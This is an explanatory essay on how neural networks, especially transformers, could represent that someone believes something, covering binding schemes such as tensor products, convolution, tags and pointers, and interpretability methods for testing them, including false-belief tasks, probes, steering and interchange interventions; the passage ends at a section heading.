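# How neural networks could represent that someone believes something, and whether the links are learned or built in

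## What it takes to represent that someone believes something

A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, such as believing that it will rain, hoping that it will, or doubting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* entry gives such states the general form "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the proposition. People often ascribe attitudes to predict what others will do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she is coming to the party, so anyone who knows this will not expect to see him there.

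A neural network that answers questions about stories, or converses with people, faces a similar task. In the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red," the agent is Anna, the attitude is believing, and the content (the proposition she believes) is that the cup is blue. The content is false, but the statement that Anna believes it is still true, because it describes her belief and not the cup.

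What Anna will do depends on all three parts. If she believes the cup is blue, she will be surprised to see that it is red, but if she wants it to be blue, she may buy paint. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), which proposes reading whole attitudes out of AI systems, applies the same point to machines. A network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a model of how things are, or a supposition.

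Associating a person with a content is also not enough. The psychologist Josef Perner proposed that a young child just associates someone who is pretending with a model of the imaginary situation. Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, replied that children also associate can-openers with kitchens, but no child concludes that can-openers believe anything about kitchens.

### Five requirements

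Anyone who can think that Anna believes the cup is blue can normally also think that Ben believes it, that Anna doubts it, or that Anna believes the door is locked. A network needs to be able to recombine the parts just as freely. A hundred people, ten attitudes and a thousand contents yield a million combinations. A network with a separate, unstructured state for each combination would have to learn them one by one, whereas a network with a reusable part for each person, attitude and content would need only 1,110 parts. Researchers can test for this ability by withholding some combinations during training and checking whether the network handles them afterwards. Success would not prove that the network contains anything like inner sentences, because the elements of a map can also be recombined, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

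The content of the belief must also be kept separate from the states that determine the network's answers about what is true. Knott explains why in *How infants learn word meanings and propositional attitudes*, which presents a small network for word learning. Someone who says that Jane believes a dog is chasing a cat asserts that Jane exists and has this belief, but asserts nothing about any dog. One can report that Jane believes a unicorn is chasing a dragon without believing in either. Leslie calls such content "decoupled", meaning that it is a copy of an ordinary description without the description's normal consequences. The separation need not be total, since Anna's opinion is some evidence about the cup when nothing else is known. But a network that has read "in reality it is red" should answer "red" when asked for the colour and "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The network also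 fails if information about reality leaks into its representation of Anna's belief.

Suppose Ben is also in the room and believes the cup is green. The network now has to keep track of who believes what. If it represents only that Anna, Ben, believing, blue and green have all come up, it cannot distinguish this situation from one in which Anna believes the cup is green and Ben believes it is blue. Researchers use the word "binding" for whatever marks which items belong together.

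The next requirement is opacity, which means that the truth of a belief report can depend on how it describes things. In Knott's example, Jane has in mind a cat that, unknown to her, belongs to the Prime Minister. "Jane believes a dog is chasing a cat" is true, but "Jane believes a dog is chasing the Prime Minister's cat" is not, although both refer to the same cat. Ordinary statements stay true when one description of a thing replaces another. If Jane is the Prime Minister's daughter and Jane sneezed, then the Prime Minister's daughter sneezed, whether or not Jane knows who her parents are. The puzzle goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* entry illustrates it with Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is, though they are the same man. Everyday speech allows exceptions.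 A speaker who points at Clark Kent can truly say that Lois believes *he* is strong, without implying that Lois would put it that way. To represent opacity, a network needs some record of the descriptions under which Anna knows the cup. If the story reveals that the cup was a wedding present, the network should not automatically add that fact to Anna's beliefs.

Finally, one attitude can contain another, as when Ben believes that Anna believes the cup is blue. Even a single attitude report contains one proposition inside another, and Knott shows that a simple scheme in which a network links each concept to a role label can't handle this. In "the mother tells the infant that a dog is chasing a cat", the mother and the dog are both agents, and the infant and the cat are both acted on. If the network superimposes the links for the two propositions, nothing indicates who is telling and who is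 chasing.

### The network's own states and the beliefs it attributes

In the running example, the network has to represent red as the actual colour and blue as the colour in an attributed belief, which is a belief that the network represents someone else as having.

Whether the red part counts as the network's own belief is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys some accounts on which believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right part in inference and action, and others on which only the overall pattern of actual and potential behaviour counts. Chalmers suggests speaking of a system's "models" and "goals" instead of its "beliefs" and "desires" when those words would prejudge whether it has a mind. A network could represent that Anna believes something whether or not it believes anything itself.

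"Reality" in the Anna sentence is only what the narrator states, which may differ from what a language model learned in training. For example, a model that learned in training to place Paris in France may process a story in which Paris is in Italy and a character thinks it is in Spain. An experiment that separates the model's representation of the character's belief (Spain) from its representation of the story's facts (Italy) doesn't show how the model represents what it learned in training (France).

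Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he suggests, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, the numbers the network computes for each input, and dispositional attitudes in the weights, the connection strengths set by training. The distinction also applies to attributed beliefs. Anna appears only in the input, so anything specific to her has to be in the activations. But a language model can store in its weights that Ptolemy thought the sun circled the earth, and this information persists from one text to the next. The weights would also have to contain any general rule, such as that people expect to find things where they left them.

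### The false-belief task

Psychologists test whether someone can attribute beliefs with the false-belief task, which asks where a person thinks an object is after somebody has moved it without that person's knowledge. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic version in 1983. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) retell it in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The test question is where Maxi will look for it when he comes home.

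Wimmer and Perner used two such sketches with children aged three to nine and counted who pointed to the original place in both. None of the 3–4-year-olds did, against 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds, according to their abstract, which is available in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Forgetting explains little of this, because in only about 20% of the cases where 4–6-year-olds answered wrongly had they forgotten where the object started. The children who answered correctly could usually also reason from the protagonist's belief when the sketches went on to say that he wanted to deceive a rival or inform a friend. In 85% of cases, they said he would send the friend to where he believed the object was and the rival to the other place, where it actually was.

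A system that reports only where the object really is will fail the false-belief task, but a system with no grasp of belief can pass by always naming the first location. Researchers therefore add a true-belief condition, a matching story in which the person sees the object being moved, so the correct answer is the new location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that only performance across both conditions is informative. They also vary the question between an explicit cue, which contains a mental verb ("thinks the book is in the"), and an implicit cue, which mentions only an action ("goes to get the book from the"). People answered 83% of the false-belief questions in this set of stories correctly, so a perfect score is the wrong standard of comparison.

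The false-belief task mainly tests insulation. It doesn't involve nested beliefs, and it may miss opacity. Apperly and Robinson (1998), in *Children's mental representation of referential relations*, told four- to six-year-olds about a character who knew only one of an object's two descriptions, for example that the object in a box was a die but not that it was also an eraser. Children who passed a standard false-belief task correctly said that he did not know the die was an eraser, but many of them then said that he knew there was an eraser in the box. As Huemer, Perner and Leahy put it in *Mental files theory of mind*, children of this age find it hard to see that a man who cannot tell by looking that the die is an eraser will not reach for it when he needs one. The finding is disputed. Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues (2015) gave 119 children aged three to six a much simpler test of opacity.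 The children found it as difficult as the false-belief task, and their scores on the two were highly correlated. Even if the two abilities go together in children, they may not in a network, so opacity needs its own test.

### Where a transformer could hold such a structure

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The network is a stack of layers, each of which reads the residual stream and adds something to it. With h for the residual stream before a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes:

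h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The second component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel, computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. For two positions with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then uses the weights to average the values, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream at the query's position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it carries over. A head whose query matches a key for "Anna" can therefore retrieve "blue", if earlier layers have stored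 the two together.

Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the strong form of this assumption as a sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, in which each φ is the direction for one concept and each α is its strength on the given input. They report good support for the claim that some concepts work this way and substantial evidence against the claim that all do. A subspace is a small set of directions that other parts of the network can read or change separately from the rest. An attention head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to different subspaces without disturbing one another. What they write stays until a later layer removes it.

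A plain sum doesn't record who believes what once two people hold different beliefs. If Anna thinks something is blue and Ben thinks it is green, the directions for Anna, Ben, blue and green add up to the same vector as they would if the beliefs were swapped, because the order of addition makes no difference. The network must also encode the pairing, either by where in the text it stores each item or by an additional marker.

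### What "built in" could mean

Training might produce that further ingredient, or it might have to be built in, meaning that the architecture or a designer supplies it before training. Claims that something is "built in" vary greatly in strength.

In its weakest sense, "built in" refers to a general operation for binding things of any kind. Attention is arguably such an operation, since it matches queries to keys in the same way whether the text is about beliefs or train times. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that humans have an innate language of thought, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes something far richer, but it too concerns thinking in general rather than thinking about minds.

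A designer could go further and build in fixed roles for agent, attitude and content, which the network learns to fill during training. Leslie's account of how humans do this has four roles: the agent, the attitude, an "anchor" in the real situation, and a description that the agent relates to the anchor. When a mother pretends that a banana is a telephone, the banana is the anchor and "it is a telephone" is the description. Anna's belief that a cup is blue has the same structure, with the cup as the anchor.

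The most demanding claim is that representing belief requires circuitry specific to believing. Leslie also holds this about people. He proposes that humans have an innate, specialised mechanism with a few primitive attitude concepts, including BELIEVE and PRETEND, that can't be broken down into simpler ones.

Belief-specific circuitry of Leslie's kind requires roles and some means of binding, but a general binding operation requires neither roles nor a concept of belief. If an ordinary transformer learned to meet all five requirements from text alone, that would be strong evidence against the need for built-in belief circuitry or built-in roles. It would not settle whether a network could learn to meet them without a built-in means of binding, because attention is built into the transformer.

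## Ways to bind an agent, an attitude and a content

Suppose Anna thinks the cup is blue and Ben thinks it is red. The concepts Anna, Ben, blue and red are active in the network, but the same concepts would be active if the two beliefs were swapped.

Labelling the roles is not enough either. The network could mark Anna and Ben as believers and blue and red as believed colours, but those labels fit both situations. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives a similar example with letters. If a network records only which letters come first and which come second, it cannot distinguish the strings "ab" and "cd" from "ad" and "cb". Likewise, the network has to record that Anna is the one who thinks the cup is blue.

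### Tensor products

Smolensky's solution is to multiply. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is a table containing every product of an entry from the first vector with an entry from the second. Let Anna = (1, 0), Ben = (0, 1), blue = (1, 0) and red = (0, 1). It does no harm that Anna and blue have the same numbers, because people and colours use separate groups of units. To hold both beliefs at once, the network adds their tables:

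M = Anna ⊗ blue + Ben ⊗ red

The two situations now look different:

| Situation | First row of M | Second row of M |
|---|---|---|
| Anna thinks blue, Ben thinks red | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anna thinks red, Ben thinks blue | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

To retrieve what Anna thinks, the network multiplies each row by the matching entry of Anna's vector and adds the results. In the first situation this gives 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) = (1, 0), which is blue. In the second it gives (0, 1), which is red. The network can also retrieve who thinks the cup is blue by multiplying each column by the matching entry of the vector for "blue" and adding the results. If both Anna and Ben think so, the result is the sum of their vectors.

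Retrieval is less accurate when people's vectors overlap, as they might for similar people. Suppose Ben is (0.6, 0.8) instead. The rows of M are then (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and querying with Anna returns (1, 0.6), which is blue plus 60% of red. Smolensky proves that, for vectors of length one, this unwanted fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two people's vectors. The network can remove the red by querying with (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with Anna's vector and 0 with Ben's. This query returns (1, 0), which is blue.

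Such a correction exists for everyone as long as no person's vector is a weighted sum of the others', so 100 dimensions allow exact retrieval for at most 100 people. Without the correction, accuracy declines gradually as people are added. If the vectors point in random directions in 100 dimensions, Smolensky's formula gives an average leak of about 8% between two people. At that rate, the leaks could add up to as much as the correct answer once about 13 people have beliefs. He considers this estimate very conservative, because leaks in opposite directions partly cancel.

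A network could also store the cup's actual colour in the same table by giving reality its own vector, as if it were another person. Any overlap between that vector and Anna's would then leak the actual colour into the network's record of her belief.

An attitude report has more than two parts, and a network cannot get by with binding them two at a time. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue but wants it to be red, while Ben believes it is red but wants it to be blue. A network that stored only pairs would record that each person has each attitude, that each attitude goes with each colour, and that each person goes with each colour. It would store exactly the same pairs if Anna believed the cup was red and wanted it to be blue, and Ben the reverse. The network therefore needs a product of all the parts together:

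Anna ⊗ believing ⊗ cup ⊗ blue

Smolensky's method allows such products, but they need many dimensions. If each of the four parts has 100 dimensions, the product has 100⁴ = 10⁸ entries. The residual stream of a large transformer has tens of thousands of dimensions at most, and a product with 10,000 entries would allow only ten dimensions for each part.

### Alternatives to the full product

A network could instead have a dedicated unit for each combination, such as a unit active only when Anna believes the cup is blue. Smolensky shows that this is a special case of the tensor product. When every vector contains a single 1, as in the first example, each cell of the table is a dedicated unit. Retrieval is then exact, with no interference from other stored beliefs. But with ten attitudes and a thousand contents, every new person requires another 10,000 units.

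A compromise is to reserve a group of units, called a slot, for each role, such as "the colour Anna thinks the cup is". The network can write any colour's vector into the slot, even one the slot has never held, but the number of slots is fixed. A transformer's token positions resemble slots, except that a longer text has more of them.

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, keeps the multiplication but compresses the result to the length of the original vectors. He uses circular convolution, written ⊛ here. For vectors x and y with n entries, numbered from 0, entry j of the result is:

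(x ⊛ y)ⱼ = Σₖ xₖ yⱼ₋ₖ, where j − k wraps around at n

This amounts to adding up the diagonals of the tensor-product table. In the two-dimensional example, one diagonal contains the cells for Anna–blue and Ben–red, and the other contains Anna–red and Ben–blue. "Anna thinks blue, Ben thinks red" therefore becomes (2, 0), and the reverse becomes (0, 2). But reducing four cells to two numbers loses information, so "both think blue" and "both think red" have the same result, (1, 1).

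In long vectors with random entries, outright collisions like this are very unlikely, and the lost information appears as noise instead. To retrieve what Anna thinks, the network convolves the stored vector with a rearranged copy of Anna's. The result only resembles blue, so the network also needs a "clean-up" memory that contains every possible answer and returns the closest. According to Plate, vectors with 512 entries can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. The number of pairs a vector can hold grows roughly in proportion to its length. Adding a third or fourth part to a product doesn't make the vector longer.

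Another proposal binds items by timing. In a model that Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde published in 1993, units fire in a repeating cycle, and units that belong together fire at the same moment. The units for Anna and blue would fire together, then those for Ben and red. The network needs no extra units for combinations and can bind items that have never appeared together. But only a few groups fit into one cycle. If a cycle lasted 25 milliseconds and each group needed five milliseconds, the network could keep only five groups apart. An ordinary transformer cannot use this method literally, because it computes each activation once per pass and has no firing times to compare.

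A network can also add the same tag vector to items that belong together. For example, Anna and blue each receive tag t₁, and Ben and red each receive t₂. This works only if the network stores the items in separate places. If it adds everything into one vector, the result is Anna + Ben + blue + red + 2t₁ + 2t₂, no matter which colour had which tag. With separate places, the network can look up Anna's tag and search for a colour with the same tag. Attention is well suited to this search. Researchers have found such tags, called binding IDs, in language models.

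Tags need little space and leave each item readable, but they require a matching step, and one tag per person isn't enough. If Anna believes the cup is blue and wants it to be red, a single tag for Anna would mix up her belief and her desire. Each attitude needs its own tag, so an item that is part of several attitudes has to carry several tags.

Networks can combine these methods. In *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, Monner and Reggia (2013) trained a network to interpret sentences about scenes with two to four objects. The network received the properties one at a time, in random order, each with a label for the object that had it. For a large red block labelled L2, the inputs were "large L2", "red L2" and "block L2". The labels were tags supplied by the researchers, but the architecture did not specify how to keep the pairs in memory. An analysis of a pared-down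 version indicated that the network had learned to do so by multiplying and adding vectors, much as in Plate's scheme. The network also handled sentences and scenes that were not in its training data.

Finally, the network can store a content in one place and a pointer to it (its address) in another. Barnden's system Conposit, described in *Connectionism, Generalization and Propositional Attitudes*, splits "Anna believes the cup is blue" into "Anna believes x" and a separate record of what x is. The pointer can be small however complicated the content is, and if Anna and Ben believe the same thing, their beliefs can point to the same record. Plate objects that following pointers is slow. An arbitrary pointer also doesn't resemble the content it points to, so the network has to look up both contents to compare two beliefs.

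To preserve insulation and opacity, the pointer also has to lead to a separate description of the cup as Anna thinks of it. If it led to the network's own record of the cup, everything in that record would be attributed to Anna as a belief, including the cup's actual colour and the fact that it was a wedding present.

### Beliefs about beliefs

"Ben believes that Anna believes the cup is blue" has two believers, just as Knott's sentence about the mother and the dog has two agents. This is the role-label problem again, except that the network has to represent which belief is inside the other as well as whose each belief is.

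Tensor products can represent nested attitudes by multiplying in a vector for each additional part. The sentence about Ben and Anna has six parts (two people, two attitudes, an object and a property), so with 100 dimensions for each part the product has 10¹² entries. Plate notes that the size grows exponentially with depth, and that Smolensky suggests a fixed limit on depth for this reason. Dedicated units have the same problem. With the hundred people, ten attitudes and thousand contents from before, one level of nesting increases the number of combinations from a million to a billion.

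With convolution, the inner belief is a vector of the ordinary length, so the network can use it as a part of the outer one:

inner = believing + believer ⊛ Anna + content ⊛ (the cup is blue)

outer = believing + believer ⊛ Ben + content ⊛ inner

Nesting one sentence inside another makes retrieval noisier. Plate built 512-entry vectors for "Mark ate the fish" and "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", and tried to retrieve who ate. For the simple sentence, the result had a similarity of 0.62 to Mark and 0.47 to John, the closest wrong answer. For the nested sentence, the figures were 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul, a much narrower margin. The network can restore the original margin by first retrieving the whole inner sentence, cleaning it up, and then retrieving who ate, but this takes an extra step.

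Convolution can also lose order, because x ⊛ y equals y ⊛ x. If the network convolved only the vectors for Ben, Anna, believing (twice) and the content, "Ben believes that Anna believes the cup is blue" would get the same vector as "Anna believes that Ben believes the cup is blue". The role labels in the formulas above prevent this. Plate found that some confusions can still occur with labels, such as mistaking the agent of an object for the object of an agent. He suggests shuffling the entries of the two vectors in different fixed ways before convolving them, so that order matters.

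Suppose a network has to represent that Ben believes that Anna believes something. Under synchronous firing, the unit for "believer" would have to fire in step with the units for both Ben and Anna, which would leave unclear whose belief contains whose. A single shared tag has the same problem. The network could use a second set of role units for the inner belief, but the number of sets would then limit how deeply beliefs could be nested. It can instead give the inner belief its own tag and store that tag, as a pointer, in the content of Ben's belief.

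Pointers handle nesting most easily. Ben's entry points to the record of Anna's belief, which points to the record of the cup being blue. Deeper nesting requires more steps, but the vectors don't have to grow. In a transformer, each step needs at least one attention layer, so the number of layers limits how many pointers the network can follow in one pass. Knott's own network avoids the overlap differently, by representing the content as a later step in a sequence.

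### Problems peculiar to attitudes

So far the difficulties would arise with any complex sentence. Barnden discusses others that are especially acute for reports of what someone thinks.

One problem is insulation, which means keeping the beliefs a network attributes to someone separate from its own conclusions. Suppose training has taught a network to output "atheist" for each communist in a certain town. This general rule exists only in the network's connections. Now John says that all the communists in another town are atheists. If the network stored this in the same way, it would start to classify those communists as atheists itself, although John may be wrong. In Barnden's example, a fund gives grants to towns whose communists are all atheists, and the network must not conclude from John's opinion that the town qualifies. The network might also have to unlearn the rule after the conversation.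 Barnden argues that it instead needs a pattern of activity that represents the general statement, which it can then bind to John.

The network should also keep the statement as vague as John left it. If he says that *most* of the communists are atheists, the network should not automatically convert "most" into a particular percentage. People probably differ in how many they mean by the word, so the network could attribute to John a belief that he does not have.

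People can also believe strange things. Barnden's example is "Micky believes that the banana can speak". A network should be able to represent this belief even if only people spoke in its training data, and even if it only replies that the idea is silly. He doubted that networks which learn to compress a sentence into a single vector could do this reliably. In 1990, David Chalmers trained such a network on 40 of 125 possible three-word active sentences and their passive versions. The network encoded about 84% of 80 new sentences correctly, and a second network that turned active sentences into passive ones succeeded on 65% of the test set. Another network, by Blank, Meeden and Marshall, learned to recognise statements in which someone does something to themselves. It failed when that person was Tarzan or Jane, apparently because neither had appeared twice in the same training statement.

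These were toy networks with tiny vocabularies, so their error rates are weak evidence about current language models, but Barnden's reasoning is still useful for comparing the schemes. Tensor products and convolution apply the same operation to "banana" and "can speak" as to any other pair, whereas a network that learns from examples how to combine words may depend on having seen similar combinations. Barnden also considers Jeff Elman's suggestion that the network could make its representation of the banana more like that of a person. This may help with jokes and metaphors, but someone who hears about Micky's belief doesn't need to decide how a banana would speak. Barnden therefore thinks a network should be able to switch such adjustments off.

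Reasoning within someone else's beliefs is a further difficulty. If John thinks that Sally is a chess master and that all chess masters are clever, he probably also believes that Sally is clever. The network could infer this by setting "John believes" aside, drawing the ordinary conclusion from the two contents, and then attributing it to John, with somewhat less confidence because people don't always draw the conclusions that follow from their beliefs. This is simpler than learning a special rule for inferences about what people believe, another for what they intend, and more for nested cases such as "John intends George to believe that Sally is clever".

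This is easy if the contents are separately accessible, as in Conposit. It is harder if "John believes that Sally is a chess master" is one blended vector, since that vector may differ greatly from the one for "Sally is a chess master". Barnden suggests that a network that has to unpack the blend each time might as well keep the parts separate from the start. This objection is weaker for tensor products. Smolensky proved that a single linear operation can extract one branch of a tree-like structure, so unpacking a belief need not take much computation.

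### What an experimenter would find

An experimenter might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, to detect whether Anna thinks the cup is blue. Every binding scheme has to make that information available somewhere, so the probe's success would not show which scheme the network uses. The schemes differ in whether a probe trained on Anna also works for Ben, and in what happens when the experimenter changes only the agent, the attitude or the content.

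If a network uses dedicated units, an experimenter should find one that is active for Anna's belief that the cup is blue but not for Ben's. Turning it off should remove Anna's belief and leave Ben's intact. If no such unit exists, the network could still be using a tensor product. Smolensky points out that dedicated units and fully distributed products can be the same representation in different coordinates, so the relevant feature may be a direction across many units.

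With a tensor product, the directions for "Anna thinks blue" and "Ben thinks blue" should overlap only as much as the vectors for Anna and Ben do, provided all the other parts are the same. With the first set of vectors above, a probe trained on Anna's beliefs would detect nothing in Ben's, and with Ben at (0.6, 0.8) its signal would be 60% as strong. With convolution, the probe should also transfer poorly between dissimilar people. Plate shows that a bound pair is, on average, uncorrelated with either of its parts, so a probe for the plain colour blue should miss the blue in Anna's belief. Under both schemes, retrieval can get noisier as the text adds more beliefs. But when people's vectors don't overlap, a full tensor product gives exact answers, whereas convolution normally still leaves some noise, so the network may confuse similar answers.

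If the network relied on synchronous firing, activity averaged over time would show that the units for Anna, Ben, blue and red were all active, but not how they were paired. To find the pairs, the experimenter would have to measure which units fire together.

If the network uses tags, a probe for blue should work no matter who holds the belief, because the tag is added separately. Swapping the tags on blue and red should make the network swap its answers about Anna and Ben, but a probe should still find each colour in its original place.

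If the network uses pointers, a probe at Anna's position may find no trace of blue. Blue should appear only in the later layers, after the network has followed the pointer. If the experimenter replaces Anna's pointer with Ben's, the network should report Ben's belief as hers. If the experimenter keeps Anna's pointer but changes the record from blue to green, the network should report that Anna thinks the cup is green, and it should report the same for anyone else whose pointer leads to that record.

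## How to test for such structure inside a trained network

Before looking for Anna's belief in a network's activations, researchers have to check that the network's answers depend on her belief. If a network reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue", it may just be repeating the only colour in the text.

### Stories in which shortcuts fail

In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the same stories. In one original story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. The model correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate. The probability was still 95% when the bag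 was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The model correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket. But when Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat, the model still answered "basket", with 99% probability.

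These errors probably have different causes. The label had a strong effect when Sam read it at the end of the story, so the model may have relied on whatever came last. That can't explain the error about Mark, because the box is mentioned after the basket. Ullman suggests that the model may have seen many similar stories in training and learned that people look for things where they no longer are. He also argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score, since a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers.

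A wrong answer also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't represent beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often fail the transparent-container story because they don't infer that someone who sees the container recognises what is in it, and a model that can represent beliefs could still make this mistake.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but researchers still design stories to rule out such shortcuts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, use two controls. The first is to mention two colours, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", so that the network cannot succeed by repeating the only colour. One model with three billion parameters scored 94% on questions about nested beliefs when the story contained one colour, but 28%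 when it contained two. It scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours because it tended to name the real one.

The second control is to randomise the order of the clauses. A network that always repeats the last colour will be right about Anna whenever the belief clause comes second and wrong whenever it comes first. Its accuracy will be about 50% overall but will differ by 100 percentage points between the two orders, so Steele and colleagues report accuracy for each order separately.

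A network could pass the test by copying the colour that follows "Anna believes". Some of the test stories therefore never state the belief: "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is". The answer is blue because Carol saw only Anna, but no clause links Carol to a colour. A true-belief condition rules out the stock answer that Ullman found.

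### Linear probes

Suppose an experimenter writes several hundred stories about Anna and Ben. In half of them Anna thinks the cup is blue and Ben thinks it is red, and in the other half the beliefs are reversed. The experimenter runs the network on each story, records the residual stream h at one layer and one token, and trains a linear probe to predict the colour that Anna has in mind:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

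The matrix A has one row of weights for "blue" and one for "red". Multiplying a row by h gives that colour's score, and b adds a constant to each score. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, as it does in attention. This training changes only A and b, not the network.

The experimenter then tests the probe on new stories, ideally with new names, objects and wording. If it succeeds, the activations contain linearly readable information about Anna's belief. Both colours have to appear in every story, because otherwise a probe that only detected the word "blue" would pass.

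As a simple control, the experimenter can shuffle the labels among the stories and train the probe again. The probe should then do no better than chance on new stories. If it does better, the experimenter has made a mistake in dividing or labelling the stories.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control that measures how much a probe can memorise. They assign every word a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. In the running example, all sentences about Anna might get the label "blue" and all sentences about Ben "red", whatever they believe. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech in an older language model, ELMo:

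| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more complex probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but object to using control tasks as that baseline. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal system for a control task memorises each word's label, so the task has little in common with real language.

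Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. A network could store Anna's colour twice, as the numbers u and c, both +1 for blue and −1 for red. If later layers compute the answer from u alone, a probe that reads c will always be right, but changing c will not affect the answer. Steele and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They trained a probe on the activations at colour words, and it perfectly distinguished words in belief clauses from words in reality clauses. Yet the subspace at those words that controlled the model's answer did not determine whether the model reported the belief or reality.

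Failure isn't conclusive either. A linear probe can miss information that the network encodes in a non-linear way.

### Steering

To find out whether the network uses a direction, the experimenter has to change the activations. One way is to average h over stories in which Anna thinks the cup is red, and subtract the average over matching stories in which she thinks it is blue. The result is a steering vector v. While the network processes "Anna believes the cup is blue", the experimenter adds it:

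h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If the network now completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "red", the direction influences the answer.

The vector v may still have little to do with Anna. If it also makes the network output that Ben thinks the cup is red, that the cup really is red and that bananas are red, then v only makes the word "red" more likely. The experimenter should test all three cases and also try random vectors of the same length. The 2026 paper *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* uses random directions and shuffled labels as controls when *reading* information along averaged directions. It compares each result with the spread of the control scores as well as their average.

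Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector found with one kind of text may not work with another. The added vector may also alter several features at once, or affect the answer by a route the network doesn't normally use.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces an activation from one story with one that the network itself computed for another. Suppose the original story is "Anna believes the cup is blue", the donor story is "Anna believes the cup is red", and both end with "Anna thinks the cup is". The experimenter first runs the network on the donor and saves the vector h at one layer and token. The experimenter then runs the original, replaces h at the same layer and token with the saved vector, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answer changes from blue to red, the saved vector contained something that determines the answer. Repeating this at every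 layer and token shows where that information is at each layer.

To score the result, the experimenter writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following and works out what answer the algorithm would give after the same exchange. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of story pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. If the network does this for 72 of 80 pairs, the score is 90%.

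A change from blue to red does not reveal *what* the vector represents. Near the end of the network, it might simply contain the word "red", ready for output. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, therefore choose pairs for which different hypotheses predict different answers. Their stories are about drinks, but the same design works for cups:

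- Original: "Anna thinks the cup is blue. Ben thinks it is red." Asked about Ben, the network answers "red".
- Donor: "Ben thinks the cup is green. Anna thinks it is yellow." Asked about Ben, the network answers "green".

The experimenter copies the vector at the last token of the donor into the original. If the vector contains the colour, the network should answer "green". If it contains only Ben's name, the answer should still be "red". If it contains a pointer to the first colour mentioned, the answer should be "blue", because that is the first colour in the original. Neither story gives "blue" without the copied vector, so this answer would be strong evidence for a pointer. Prakash and colleagues observed the pointer result and, in later layers, the result for the colour itself.

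### Distributed alignment search

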